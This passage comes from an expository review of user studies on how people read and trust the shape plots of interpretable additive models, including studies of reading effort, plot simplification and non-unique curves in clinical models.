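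Eleven people are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the result suggests that the successes in the previous section may not be typical. The people who spotted the asthma effect and the filled-in oxygen values had built the models themselves and examined the curves critically, whereas most of the eleven accepted the plots without question.

The 2024 experiment contained the same two faults, missing values and redundant features, and participants rated how likely each was. The two ratings correlated at 0.76, although the faults are unrelated, which suggests that people differed mostly in how suspicious they were in general. More suspicious participants also answered the five questions more accurately, while those who were more confident in their answers did worse.

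### Trust and decisions

In the survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names swapped, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and those reading EBM charts were more sceptical than those reading SHAP charts, which is a point in favour of additive models. But few participants in any group wrote down a specific suspicion, and the swap did not significantly affect whether people thought the model was ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it as more ready than not. People with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

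Kaur and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who varied the number of features in a linear model and whether people could see its inner workings. People found it easier to work out the output of a model with few features. Neither change affected how willing they were to follow the model's predictions. Too much transparency could lead people to follow the model when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much information.

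The Münster doctors had to decide which of the eight plots to keep in the model. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some doctors kept only plots that matched their medical knowledge, while others kept many and intended to treat the model's output with caution. So doctors who mostly read the plots correctly still disagreed about what to do with them. Hegselmann and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these choices would have helped patients, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

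### Why some plots are hard to read

The shape of a curve matters a lot. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The 144 curves came from three types of additive model, one of them built partly from neural networks. All 57 had answered every question on a test of reading line charts correctly, and another 26 people had failed it. The number of kinks, meaning the peaks and valleys of a curve, predicted the ratings best:

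$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{kinks}).$$

A formula that predicts effort ratings from the number of kinks gives 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. The first kink adds 0.95 to the predicted rating, and the twelfth adds only 0.11. The formula explains 86.4 percent of the variance in ratings averaged over at least twelve people per curve, so it would predict one person's rating less well. The researchers removed all labels from the plots. Participants reported their own effort, but in a preliminary analysis, more people misread values on the curves with higher predicted effort.

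The number of plots matters too. Abdul and colleagues measured how long 305 people took to study and memorise sets of 4, 8 or 12 features. On a logarithmic scale, each bent curve added about twice as much reading time as a straight line in its own plot, and nearly three times as much as a single bar. The study can't separate the effect of more curves from the effect of more bends, because nearly all the bent curves had a similar number of bends, which made the two counts multicollinear. When the researchers entered both in a regression, extra bends seemed to make reading faster, and they then merged the two counts into one measure.

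The Münster team could have trained its model on 714 features, which would have produced 714 curves and more than 254,000 heat maps. A later review of 80 curves took three minutes per plot. At that pace, one team would need more than six years of full-time work to review them all. Cutting the model to 34 curves and 34 heat maps lowered the AUC from 0.872 to 0.850. Nearly all of this loss came from dropping features, since keeping only 34 of the 561 possible heat maps lowered the AUC by only 0.002.

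In their comments, the doctors complained most often about risks that fluctuate with small changes in a feature and about heat maps with weak colours and no clear borders. The heat maps were faint partly because they shared a colour scale with the much stronger curves. Even so, the doctors judged statements about heat maps about as accurately as statements about curves. In the later review, two physicians removed every heat map, which suggests that deciding whether a heat map makes medical sense is harder than reading it.

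The log-odds scale probably adds to the difficulty, since the same step on a curve means a different change in probability for different patients, but none of these experiments compared it with another scale. The Münster plots used log-odds, but the statements about breathing rate, for example, concerned only where the risk is higher or lower, which is the same in log-odds as in probability.

### Simpler plots and what they cost

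When jagged curves and long lists of features make the plots hard to read, designers can simplify them. Abdul and colleagues built a method that drops the least predictive features, replaces the most nearly linear curves with single multipliers, shown as bars, and smooths the remaining curves. It retrains the model for many combinations of these changes, so a designer can choose a balance between accuracy and reading time.

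In the main experiment, 398 people each saw one of three models of Boston house prices: a full additive model, a simplified one, or a sparse linear model shown only as bars. The simplified model was about as accurate as the full one, and people studied it faster and redrew its effects from memory more accurately. But when people could see the charts and had to say how much the price would change if one feature moved from one value to another, their errors were smallest with the full curves, larger with the simplified model, and largest with the bars. Some participants struggled with the multiplication that the bars required, while the curves only required looking up two values and subtracting.

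So simplification improved memory and speed but made people worse at the task for which they would most likely consult the plots. In simulations on four datasets, the model could be simplified without losing accuracy on some, but on others every gain in readability made it less accurate.

Simplifying the curves may also change what they mean. As Abdul and colleagues removed or straightened some curves, the remaining ones became more wiggly to compensate for the lost accuracy, so they increased the smoothing to prevent this. But smoothing doesn't stop a curve from absorbing the effect of a correlated feature that was removed from the model. A sparser model can also still perform worse for small groups.

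A designer could instead smooth only the plot and leave the model's predictions unchanged, but the plot would then no longer describe those predictions exactly.

A smooth plot can also hide problems in the data. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that developers use their formula to choose models with less demanding plots. For the oxygen ratio, this would favour a smooth spline over the jumpy tree-based curve, yet only the jump showed that something was wrong with the data. The Münster team handled that problem better by giving unknown values their own bin and plotting it separately. Together with other changes to the data preparation, this left the AUC practically unchanged, at 0.852 instead of 0.851.

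Interactive displays are another common proposal. Kaur, Nori and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hohman and colleagues in which interactivity was important to data scientists' understanding of additive models. Zhong and colleagues suggest a carefully designed interactive display to help people take in the many feature sets that good models can use. In the 2024 experiment, however, the dashboards raised mental effort without improving accuracy, and participants called them burdensome. A simpler tool with a narrower purpose might do better. None of these experiments tested written annotations, such as a label marking a dip as filled-in values.

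### Curves that aren't unique

In the experiments on understanding, each participant saw the plots of one trained model. Nobody saw a second model with the same accuracy and different curves. The studies therefore leave several of the problems with uniqueness untested:

- **Interchangeable features.** Do readers realise that a step in the age curve could equally belong to the blood-pressure curve?
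- **Cancelling curves.** Do readers combine two opposing curves before they draw a conclusion, and does a concurvity penalty help them?
- **Movable main effects.** Do readers check the heat maps before they call a drug harmless, and do they make fewer mistakes after purification?
- **Equally good models.** Does a band, a range of importance or a second set of curves make readers appropriately cautious?

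The test with the duplicated education column comes closest to the first of these, but it measured only whether people noticed the redundancy. On the last, the Münster team could have displayed confidence intervals and the distribution of the data, but left both out to keep the evaluation simple. None of the studies tested the usual NAM plot, which shows the ensemble's lines over bars that mark where the data are.

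Measures of reading effort can't replace such tests. Suppose two identical features have the curves $3x$ and $-2x$. Neither curve has a kink, so the formula gives both plots the lowest possible effort, but the second plot shows a falling effect even though the outcome rises with the feature.

The Münster model had one curve for the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and separate curves for the components of that score. The total is the sum of its components, so an effect could shift between these curves almost freely. Hegselmann and colleagues noticed this while preparing the questionnaire, and write that readers must interpret such curves as a group, which contradicts the idea of a model made of separate parts. The questionnaire still covered the plots one at a time, so a doctor could have answered every question about one of these curves correctly without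 knowing how much of the effect belonged to it.

The stroke example would make a simple test. One group of doctors could receive the plots with the whole step in the age curve, and another group the plots with the whole step in the blood-pressure curve. Both groups would then estimate the risk of a 65-year-old with low blood pressure. Doctors who only read the plots correctly would estimate a high risk in the first group and a low risk in the second. Those who also understood the limits of the data would say that they can't tell from this study.
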